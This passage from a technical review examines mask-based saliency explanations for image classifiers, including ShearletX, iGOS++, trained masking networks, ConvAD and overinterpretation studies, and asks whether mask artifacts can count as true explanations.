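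D is the shearlet transform and D⁻¹ is its inverse. The random noise u replaces the masked coefficients, and its range is fitted to the image's coefficients at each size and angle. The λ₁ term penalizes the number of coefficients kept. The λ₂ term penalizes whatever remains visible in the picture, which removes the blurry leftovers that made CartoonX, an earlier wavelet method, hard to read.

ShearletX has 49 mask values per pixel, about 3.2 million for a 256×256 image, so its search has more freedom than a search over a pixel mask. If ShearletX avoids artifacts, the reason cannot be a shortage of free values.

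Kolek and colleagues prove that masking shearlet coefficients cannot create a new edge in a continuous image, meaning one with unlimited resolution. At a point where the image is smooth in some direction, the coefficients shrink faster than any power of the shearlet's size as that size approaches zero. At an edge they shrink more slowly. Masking multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, which cannot make it larger, so a smooth point stays smooth. Every edge in the masked image therefore lies where the original has an edge with the same orientation. Kolek and colleagues prove a similar result for wavelets, but it covers only the positions of edges, not their orientation.

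The guarantee is only approximate for real images, because they are made of pixels. For example, if four pixels with values of 100, 110, 120 and 130 are encoded with the averages and differences described above, deleting the two finest coefficients gives 105, 105, 125 and 125. The step in the middle doubles from 10 to 20, although the mask only removed detail. The theorem also applies only to the finished explanation, in which the masked coefficients are zero. During the search, the classifier receives noise in their place, which adds edges. ShearletX draws 16 noise samples at each of 300 steps, which makes it hard for a mask to depend on any one sample.

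The measurements on 500 ImageNet images agree with the theory. ShearletX's hallucination scores were moderately higher on average than those of smooth pixel masks, but its worst scores were far lower than those of unconstrained pixel masks. Kolek and colleagues note that a score of around 0.01 corresponds to very few visible false edges. They used a shearlet-based edge detector because they found it more reliable than a standard one, but this choice could favor their method somewhat.

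Their hallucinated barn example shows why such a score is useful. The photograph shows a barn, and the network labels it correctly. The unconstrained pixel mask keeps that label, but does so by creating an artificial barn from edges that are not in the photograph. Checking only the label and its probability would not reveal this artifact.

ShearletX also retained more class probability than smooth pixel masks relative to the amount of image information it kept, by all three measures of information that Kolek and colleagues used. In a picture of a child playing a harp, it separated the harp from the child, which a smooth mask could not do. However, one explanation took 54 seconds in their timing test, compared with 12 seconds for a smooth mask.

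The theorem covers only introduced edges. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of wavelet coefficients, just as it is of pixels, so some coefficients raise the score and others lower it. A search can keep the ones that raise it and drop the rest, as in the linear example. People can be misled in the same way. A printed 8 with its left side erased looks like a 3, although nobody has added a stroke.

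This makes one of Kolek and colleagues' examples hard to interpret. A network labeled a picture of clothes hangers "crab", and ShearletX produced an image in which a crab is visible. They think this image reveals the crab-like pattern that the classifier detected. But the search could also have created the crab by erasing everything in the picture that didn't look like one. Running ShearletX on the same picture for a few labels that the classifier had rejected would help to decide between these explanations.

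### Requiring one mask to destroy and preserve

*iGOS++* (Khorram, Lawson and Li, 2021) adds a preservation objective to I-GOS because I-GOS masks broke up objects without covering them. On an image of a tiger beetle, I-GOS marked only scattered points along the legs, while iGOS++ marked the entire legs. With iGOS++, 6% of the pixels were enough for a confidence of 99.2%.

The obvious approach is to add a preservation term to the deletion objective. Khorram and colleagues found that this worked poorly and that optimizing two masks together worked better. With m_d for the deletion mask, m_p for the preservation mask and m = m_d·m_p for their product, the objective is

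minimize over m_d, m_p: f_c(x_{m_d}) − f_c(x_{1−m_p}) + f_c(x_m) − f_c(x_{1−m}) + λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂·BTV(m)

The image x_m lacks the selected region, and x_{1−m} shows only that region. The product of the two masks is low wherever either mask is low, so the final explanation roughly combines the two regions, and both penalties apply to the combination.

BTV stands for bilateral total variation:

BTV(m) = Σ_u exp(−∇x(u)²/σ²) · ‖∇m(u)‖_β^β

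The second factor is the ordinary TV penalty, and the first reduces it where the image changes. With σ = 20, a brightness difference of 1 leaves the penalty almost intact, while a difference of 80 multiplies it by about 0.0000001. A mask can therefore follow the outline of a thin pole almost without penalty, but sharp marks in a clear sky still incur nearly the full penalty. This should suppress introduced evidence where it is easiest to create. In fur or foliage, where neighboring pixels differ anyway, the penalty nearly disappears and gives little protection against a scattered selection.

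Khorram and colleagues tested the components separately on ImageNet with ResNet-50.

| Version | Deletion, 224×224 | Insertion, 224×224 | Deletion, 28×28 | Insertion, 28×28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GOS (deletion only) | 0.042 | 0.585 | 0.106 | 0.599 |
| Preservation only | 0.076 | 0.619 | 0.132 | 0.723 |
| Both objectives, one mask | 0.032 | 0.618 | 0.204 | 0.510 |
| Full iGOS++ | 0.033 | 0.726 | 0.093 | 0.728 |
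| iGOS++ without noise | 0.049 | 0.594 | 0.090 | 0.711 |
| iGOS++ without BTV | 0.025 | 0.674 | 0.081 | 0.683 |
| iGOS++ with a fixed step size | 0.033 | 0.570 | 0.105 | 0.706 |

The full method improves the insertion score by about 0.13 to 0.14 at both resolutions, the gain that Li later reported. But at 224×224, the two-sided objective achieves little by itself. The insertion score is 0.594 without noise, barely above I-GOS, and is lower than I-GOS with a fixed step size. At 28×28, most of the gain remains when either the noise is removed or the step size is fixed.

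Removing the bilateral TV penalty improves deletion scores and worsens insertion scores, the same pattern Qi and colleagues found when they removed ordinary TV from I-GOS. The experiment compares bilateral TV only with no TV, so it does not show whether bilateral TV is better than ordinary TV.

Khorram and colleagues consider it unlikely that an adversarial mask could satisfy both objectives, but the scattered mask in the linear example does.

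Another problem is that a picture can contain more evidence than the network needs. Li's group divided each of 5,000 ImageNet images into a 7×7 grid and searched for regions that kept at least 90% of the network's confidence. About 30% of the images had more than one such region, even when any two could share at most one of the 49 cells. In a picture of a school bus, a small patch was enough for a confident prediction, but removing it hardly lowered the confidence. A two-sided mask for such a picture has to cover all the alternatives, and a user can't tell from it that any one of them would have been enough.

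The best evidence that iGOS++ can find real detail comes from the COVID-19 classifier mentioned earlier. The mask highlighted a printed letter "R" on the X-ray, and the classifier predicted COVID-19 with 43% confidence from the 6% of pixels around it. Khorram and colleagues then tested, without the mask, whether printed text affected the prediction. They blurred X-rays from patients with COVID-19 and with ordinary pneumonia until the classifier labeled them normal, then restored only the printed text, using boxes from a separate text detector. In the examples they show, the classifier then predicted COVID-19. Removing the text from the training and test images raised the share of COVID-19 cases the classifier found from 91.9% to 94.5%. The masks had a resolution of 32×32, which is much finer than the 8×8 Grad-CAM map that missed the letter but much coarser than one value per pixel.

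### Training one network to produce the masks

Dabkowski and Gal's masking network resists image-specific artifacts because it uses the same weights for every image. Training minimizes the average objective over 250,000 images, so a pattern that exploits a peculiarity of one image improves only one of the 250,000 terms.

Sharing a masking network's weights across images does not protect against a pattern that works on many images. If removing pixels in a particular texture lowers almost any class score, the network can learn to apply that texture to every image. Phang and colleagues warn that masking networks trained against a fixed classifier can learn adversarial perturbations. They report that objectives based on deletion alone performed extremely poorly in that setting.

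Their remedy is to keep training the classifier on masked images and to store up to 30 earlier versions of it. The masking network trains against versions from this pool, so it gains little by exploiting a weakness of any one version. With deletion and preservation objectives combined, localization error fell from 35.7% with a fixed classifier to 33.4% with the pool. But the resulting masks show what could matter to any classifier of this kind, and Phang and colleagues acknowledge that such masks may be inadequate for explaining one particular classifier, which is usually what the user wanted.

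The networks may also avoid artifacts because they work from coarse information. Phang and colleagues' masking network has only two convolutional layers and takes the classifier's hidden activations as input. With the pool of classifiers, its localization error was 71.9% using only the earliest and sharpest of five layers, and 33.2% using only the last two. The last layer has a resolution of 7×7. A mask built mainly from such activations is unlikely to contain a pixel-level pattern, but it is also too coarse to mark a small red dot on a retina.

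A network can learn to produce these masks from very few images. With ten training images per class, the localization error was 38.5%, compared with 35.8% after full training, which suggests that the network learns a general rule for finding objects. The masks do depend on the classifier, since they changed more and more as Phang and colleagues replaced its weights with random values, layer by layer. But a rule for finding objects would score well on localization even if the classifier had recognized the picture from its background.

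A trained masking network can also predict the label and encode it in the mask's shape, as in the single-pixel code from *Have We Learned to Explain?*. Phang and colleagues' network could easily do this because it reads the classifier's last layers, which nearly contain the predicted label.

A fixed classifier cannot learn a new code, although the masking network may discover shapes to which the classifier already responds. Continued training of the classifier makes a new code possible, but two features of Phang and colleagues' procedure should make one harder to develop. Steps that improve the masking network leave the classifier's weights unchanged, and a code would have to work with many stored versions of the classifier. Phang and colleagues did not test for codes directly. The 2019 experiment with digits and rectangles suggests a simple check of whether the predicted label stays the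 same when random additional patches are revealed.

### Switching off units instead of replacing pixels

Replacing pixels produces images that are part photograph and part filling, and the choice of filling affects the result. *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) uses no filling. Its algorithm, ConvAD, carries the mask through the network alongside the image and switches off the hidden units that correspond to masked regions.

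Before most convolutions, ConvAD computes the share of each unit's inputs that is still visible. If this share is no higher than a threshold τ, ConvAD sets the unit's activation to zero. The resulting pattern of active units becomes the mask for the next layer. Chanchal and colleagues used τ = 0 in their experiments, so ConvAD zeroed a unit only when the mask covered all of its inputs. They prove that ConvAD leaves the network's output unchanged when nothing is masked, and point out that this does not hold for Balasubramanian and Feizi's earlier method, which fills the border of a hidden area from neighboring values.

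An experiment compared ConvAD with several fixed fillings on three networks and three datasets, using 150 images from each dataset. The goal was to find a minimal set of pixels in each image that kept the label. In a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, the network classified all of these sets as "ibex", but only the set found with ConvAD included any part of the animal. The sets found with fixed fillings look much like the artifacts of gradient descent, although no gradient search was used. Flexible pixel selection combined with an artificial filling may be enough to produce such artifacts.

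Chanchal and colleagues then pasted the selected pixels onto 100 plain backgrounds and 100 photographs of other classes. On plain backgrounds, pixels found with ConvAD usually kept the label more often than pixels found with a fixed filling. They were less reliable on photographs, where only about 20% of the pasted versions kept the label, even when the original selection had to retain 90% of the model's confidence. ConvAD's selections also transferred better to other networks.

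The selections found with different fillings overlapped substantially, with Dice scores from 0.56 to 0.78, where 1 means identical regions. Their Dice scores with ConvAD's selections were at most 0.47. The way a method removes pixels can therefore change the explanation considerably, even for the same network and picture.

The defense is weak against scattered masks. ResNet-50's first layer processes 7×7-pixel windows. If a mask keeps 1,000 of 50,000 pixels at random, about 63% of those windows contain at least one kept pixel. The units for those windows stay on and respond to a mixture of kept and masked content, which Chanchal and colleagues call leakage. In the deletion game, deleting 1,000 scattered pixels would almost never remove a whole window, so it would switch off almost no units.

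ConvAD has so far worked with ReX, a search based on a theory of causation, and with LIME and Grad-CAM. None of these optimizes a mask by gradient descent. Combining ConvAD with gradient descent would take further work, because its threshold turns units on or off abruptly and has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A smooth substitute would allow partly active units, which would permit the faint masks that a strict threshold rules out.

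## Whether an artifact can be a true explanation

All the defenses against mask artifacts assume that users lose nothing when an artifact disappears. The argument behind this assumption has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation should show what the model used on this image.
2. A mask artifact works through responses that played no part in the original prediction.
3. An artifact therefore explains nothing about that prediction, and suppressing it loses nothing.

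Sagemüller and Verdier come close to this argument when they call adversarial effects "hardly relevant for saliency purposes". Their only reason is that such effects do not necessarily involve the features behind the original classification. This makes a suspicious mask unreliable, but it is not enough to establish the conclusion.

An artifact cannot be a true explanation by definition, since the term excludes any pattern that marks the evidence the model used. But a user looking at a scattered mask still has to find out whether it is an artifact, and a smoothness penalty removes scattered masks whether or not they are artifacts.

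### Real contributions from one side of a sum

The premise about responses holds for introduced evidence. The edge-sensitive unit described earlier responds only to an edge that the mask creates, so it cannot have contributed to the prediction for the unaltered photograph. When Wagner and colleagues ran their search without a defense, they obtained nearly a thousand different labels from a plain black image, and all the evidence for those labels came from the mask.

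The premise is false for selected evidence, because the scattered background pixels in the linear example added to the unaltered image's score and so contributed to the original prediction.

Marking artifacts can mislead even when their effects on the model's output are real. Suppose one division of a company makes a profit of 10, while another breaks even with 225 in sales and 225 in costs. An accountant who explains the company's profit by listing 10 of the second division's sales has reported real sales. But another accountant could use the same books to explain a loss of 10 by listing 10 of that division's costs.

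The soundness score of Gupta and colleagues measures this fault. If a logistic function turns the score of the linear example into a probability, the losing class has a probability of about 0.00005 on the full image. A mask that reveals the negative background pixels first, and the rest in random order, keeps the losing class's probability close to 1 until about 98% of the image is visible. Gupta and colleagues use a floor of 0.001, so the soundness score is about 0.001.

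This score is evidence against the claim that the class won because of the scattered pixels, though they did support the class. A map of both the 225 in favor and the 225 against would not mislead anyone, and it would show how much the prediction depends on the two cancelling out.

### Answers to a different question

Users sometimes want to know what would change the output rather than what the model used, and an artifact is a correct answer to the first question. The faint mask in the linear example does bring the classifier to the point of changing its decision. It is more informative about how small a change is enough than about which pixels matter, since many other selections of background pixels would work as well.

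Masks in general depend on what the search is set up to find, so "what the model used" can mean several things. Trędowicz and colleagues got different masks when they ran the same search on the same pictures with three targets: the class probability, a transformer's summary of the whole image, and its representation of the separate patches. Besides sufficient and complete explanations, Kelly and Chockler define a kind that must also reproduce the model's original confidence.

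Fong and Vedaldi regard artifacts as informative about the network, but exclude them because the network almost never encounters such images in normal operation. They define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a model responds to certain inputs, and they measure its faithfulness by its expected error over those inputs. For example, a rule might be that rotating a picture by up to 15 degrees leaves the label unchanged. An artifact supports the rule that one particular photograph, altered in one particular way, gets a different label. This rule is true, but it covers only a single picture that no camera would produce.

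This is a good reason to suppress artifacts in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but a weaker one wherever an attacker can choose the input. Normal operation also cannot be the only standard, because photographs with smooth grey or blurred holes do not normally occur either. An inpainting network could remedy this by filling the holes with plausible content, but Kolek and colleagues deliberately avoid using one. If the network replaces the deleted evidence convincingly, the classifier keeps its label, and the mask can omit the part of the picture that the label depended on.

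Gupta and colleagues reject the term "artifact". They argue that it has no meaning when an evaluation uses only the network and its data, because a pattern that looks wrong to a person may still influence the network. They still smooth their masks, but justify this by its effect on soundness. They acknowledge that their scores do not measure whether people can interpret a mask. Kolek and colleagues define artifacts as artificial edges, which also avoids relying on human taste but covers only introduced evidence.

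### Networks that classify meaningless pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, argue that networks actually rely on patterns that people find meaningless. They define overinterpretation as a classifier finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image where people see nothing relevant. Overinterpretation can arise from real regularities in the data. For example, one cancer classifier relied on rulers, which appeared in pictures when dermatologists already suspected cancer.

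Carter and colleagues' search is a preservation game with no smoothness constraint. Starting from the whole image, it repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the network's confidence least, replacing it with the dataset's average value. The pixels masked last rank highest. They call the smallest set of remaining pixels that keeps the confidence above a chosen threshold a sufficient input subset. Masking one pixel at a time would take about 4 billion runs of the network for an ImageNet picture with 89,401 pixels, so for ImageNet they rank pixels by the gradient with respect to the mask and remove 100 at a time.

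On CIFAR-10, the pixel subsets that gave 99% confidence covered an average of 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, depending on the network. Four people who saw only the highest-ranked 5% of pixels classified 100 images with 19.2% accuracy. With half of the pixels visible, their accuracy was 68.2%. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed about 9% of the pixels on average for 90% confidence, and these pixels clustered along the image borders. The subset for a pizza lay mostly on the plate and the table, and the subset for a traffic light consisted of sky.

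Carter and colleagues then kept only the highest-ranked 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, set the rest to zero, and trained new networks on the resulting images. The table gives accuracy on test images.

| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Full images | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Full images | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
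| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Both the original networks and new ones classified the selected pixels almost as accurately as full images. Carter and colleagues conclude that these pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. If so, many masks that look like artifacts are accurate explanations of networks that rely on patterns people cannot recognize.

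### What the retraining results leave open

The original networks' high accuracy on the selected pixels is weak evidence, because the search chose those pixels to preserve the predicted class. Carter and colleagues did not run the search for labels the networks had not predicted. The soundness tests on CIFAR-10 suggest that an unsmoothed search would often have found pixels to support a wrong label too.

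Retraining is less convincing than it looks because the positions of the pixels can reveal the label, even to new networks that played no part in choosing them. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on binary masks from gradient-based explanation methods, without any pixel values. The network reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for full images. Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the predicted class instead of the true one, which keeps the correct label out of the masks for misclassified images, but the masks can still reveal what the selecting network predicted.

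Their supplement contains a sign that this happened. They trained each type of network on pixels that the other types had selected, with these results:

| Network that selected the pixels | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The accuracy depends almost entirely on which network selected the pixels. A ResNet20 reaches 92.5% when it learns from full images, but 94.9% when it learns from 5% of the pixels, chosen by the more accurate ResNet18. On CIFAR-10-C, a collection of distorted test images, its accuracy rises from 69.4% to 75.1%, which equals ResNet18's own accuracy on full images. The most likely explanation is that the choice of pixels encodes ResNet18's prediction, but Carter and colleagues see the results as evidence that the patterns are valid for any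 architecture. Training a network on the masks alone would help decide between these interpretations, but they report no such test.

The random pixels avoid this leak because their positions do not depend on the image. Accuracy of 50% to 54% from a random 5% of pixels therefore shows that sparse pixels contain a good deal of usable information. The four participants saw no training images, so people might do better with practice.

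On ImageNet, random pixels did almost as well as selected ones. Carter and colleagues trained and tested Inception v3 on 10% of pixels, and it reached 71.4% accuracy with selected pixels and 64.5% with random ones. ResNet-50 reached 65.7% and 55.7%, respectively. Inception v3's top-five accuracy was higher with random pixels, at 85.4% against 83.7%.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports a similar effect on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. A network retrained after 90% of the pixels were removed at random was still 62.0% accurate, but one retrained after a single random rectangle of the same area was removed was 5.3% accurate. The pixels left by random removal are scattered evenly, so they still form a low-resolution copy of the whole picture.

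Retraining shows what a network can learn from sparse pixels, which may differ from what a network trained on whole photographs uses. When Carter and colleagues tested the new ResNet18 networks on full images, accuracy was only 20.9%. They note that full images are unfamiliar to these networks, which may also rely on different features from the original networks.

### The dilemma for smooth masks

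A warning from Carter and colleagues applies even if the retraining evidence is weaker than it appears. If a network relies on patterns that people find meaningless, a faithful explanation should show them. A method that favors natural-looking explanations may instead convince users that the network works as intended.

Suppose one classifier recognizes a dog by its outline and another by a faint texture in its fur. Both smooth and unconstrained masks can hide this difference. An unconstrained mask may consist of scattered pixels for both classifiers, because the one that relies on the outline also has weaknesses that the optimization can exploit.

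Benchmarks may not settle whether an artifact can be a true explanation, because some score maps higher just for being smooth. Song and colleagues took finished saliency maps and either blurred them or replaced each value with the maximum in its neighborhood. Neither operation can add information about the network, because both use only the map. Yet scores improved in 74 to 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR, which retrains the classifier, and in 76 to 78 of 81 on ROAD, which doesn't need to.

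They also prove, using a two-pixel image, that a map can score better while containing less information about the model. Only the first pixel determines the label, but the model is equally likely to treat either pixel as important. One map marks the pixel the model treats as important. Another always marks the first pixel, so it reveals nothing about the model, but it scores better because removing the first pixel always destroys the information about the label. Smooth maps may have a similar advantage in photographs, where the pixels of an object usually lie together.

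### Experiments that could separate the cases

Carter and colleagues found that one ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of its selected 5% subsets. On the same subsets, accuracy was 25.8% for a second ResNet18 trained on the same data from a different random start, 29.2% for ResNet20, and 27.5% for VGG16. They infer that different networks rely on different real patterns, but the subsets could also be artifacts, since artifacts often fail to transfer too.

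*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared minimal sufficient pixel sets for 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The search starts with large rectangles and gradually refines them. The average set size ranged from 5% of the image for one ConvNeXt network to 25% for an Inception-ResNet. In a picture of a seashell, a ResNet's set was in a completely different place from the others.

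These differences do not come from the networks alone. Kelly and colleagues report that sets from their search almost always overlap the object, unlike the patches of sky and border pixels that Carter and colleagues found. Carter and colleagues also found smaller sets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, while Kelly and colleagues found larger sets for all 15 networks. This may be because Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence, whereas Kelly and colleagues required only that the label stay the same.

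Even a minor detail of the search can change which pixels it selects. On CIFAR-10, the pixels selected for ResNet20 were concentrated along the bottom border because of how the algorithm chose between equally good pixels. When Carter and colleagues broke these ties at random, the selected pixels were closer to the center.

If scattered masks came only from fragile patterns, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks should produce recognizable ones. Bansal and colleagues found smoother masks for a robust network. But Carter and colleagues found sparse, unrecognizable subsets for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network too, though they tested only one such network and their search had no smoothness constraint.

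They had more success with input dropout, which sets a random 20% of pixels to zero during both training and testing. The sufficient subsets grew. ResNet18's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on distorted images but fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary ones. Carter and colleagues suggest that the missing pixels disrupt misleading patterns in the data. Training with missing pixels may also make a network less likely to respond strangely to masked images. Combining several networks into an ensemble also enlarged the subsets.

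A more direct test is to change the suspected evidence in unmasked pictures, as Wagner and colleagues did when they swapped the colors of school buses. One of the subsets Carter and colleagues found for a giant panda includes bamboo. Photographs of bamboo without pandas, and of pandas without bamboo, would show how much the network relies on the bamboo. Changing the texture of a dog's fur but not its outline should affect one of the two dog classifiers much more than the other. Scattered pixels are harder to test this way because the user first has to work out what they have in common.
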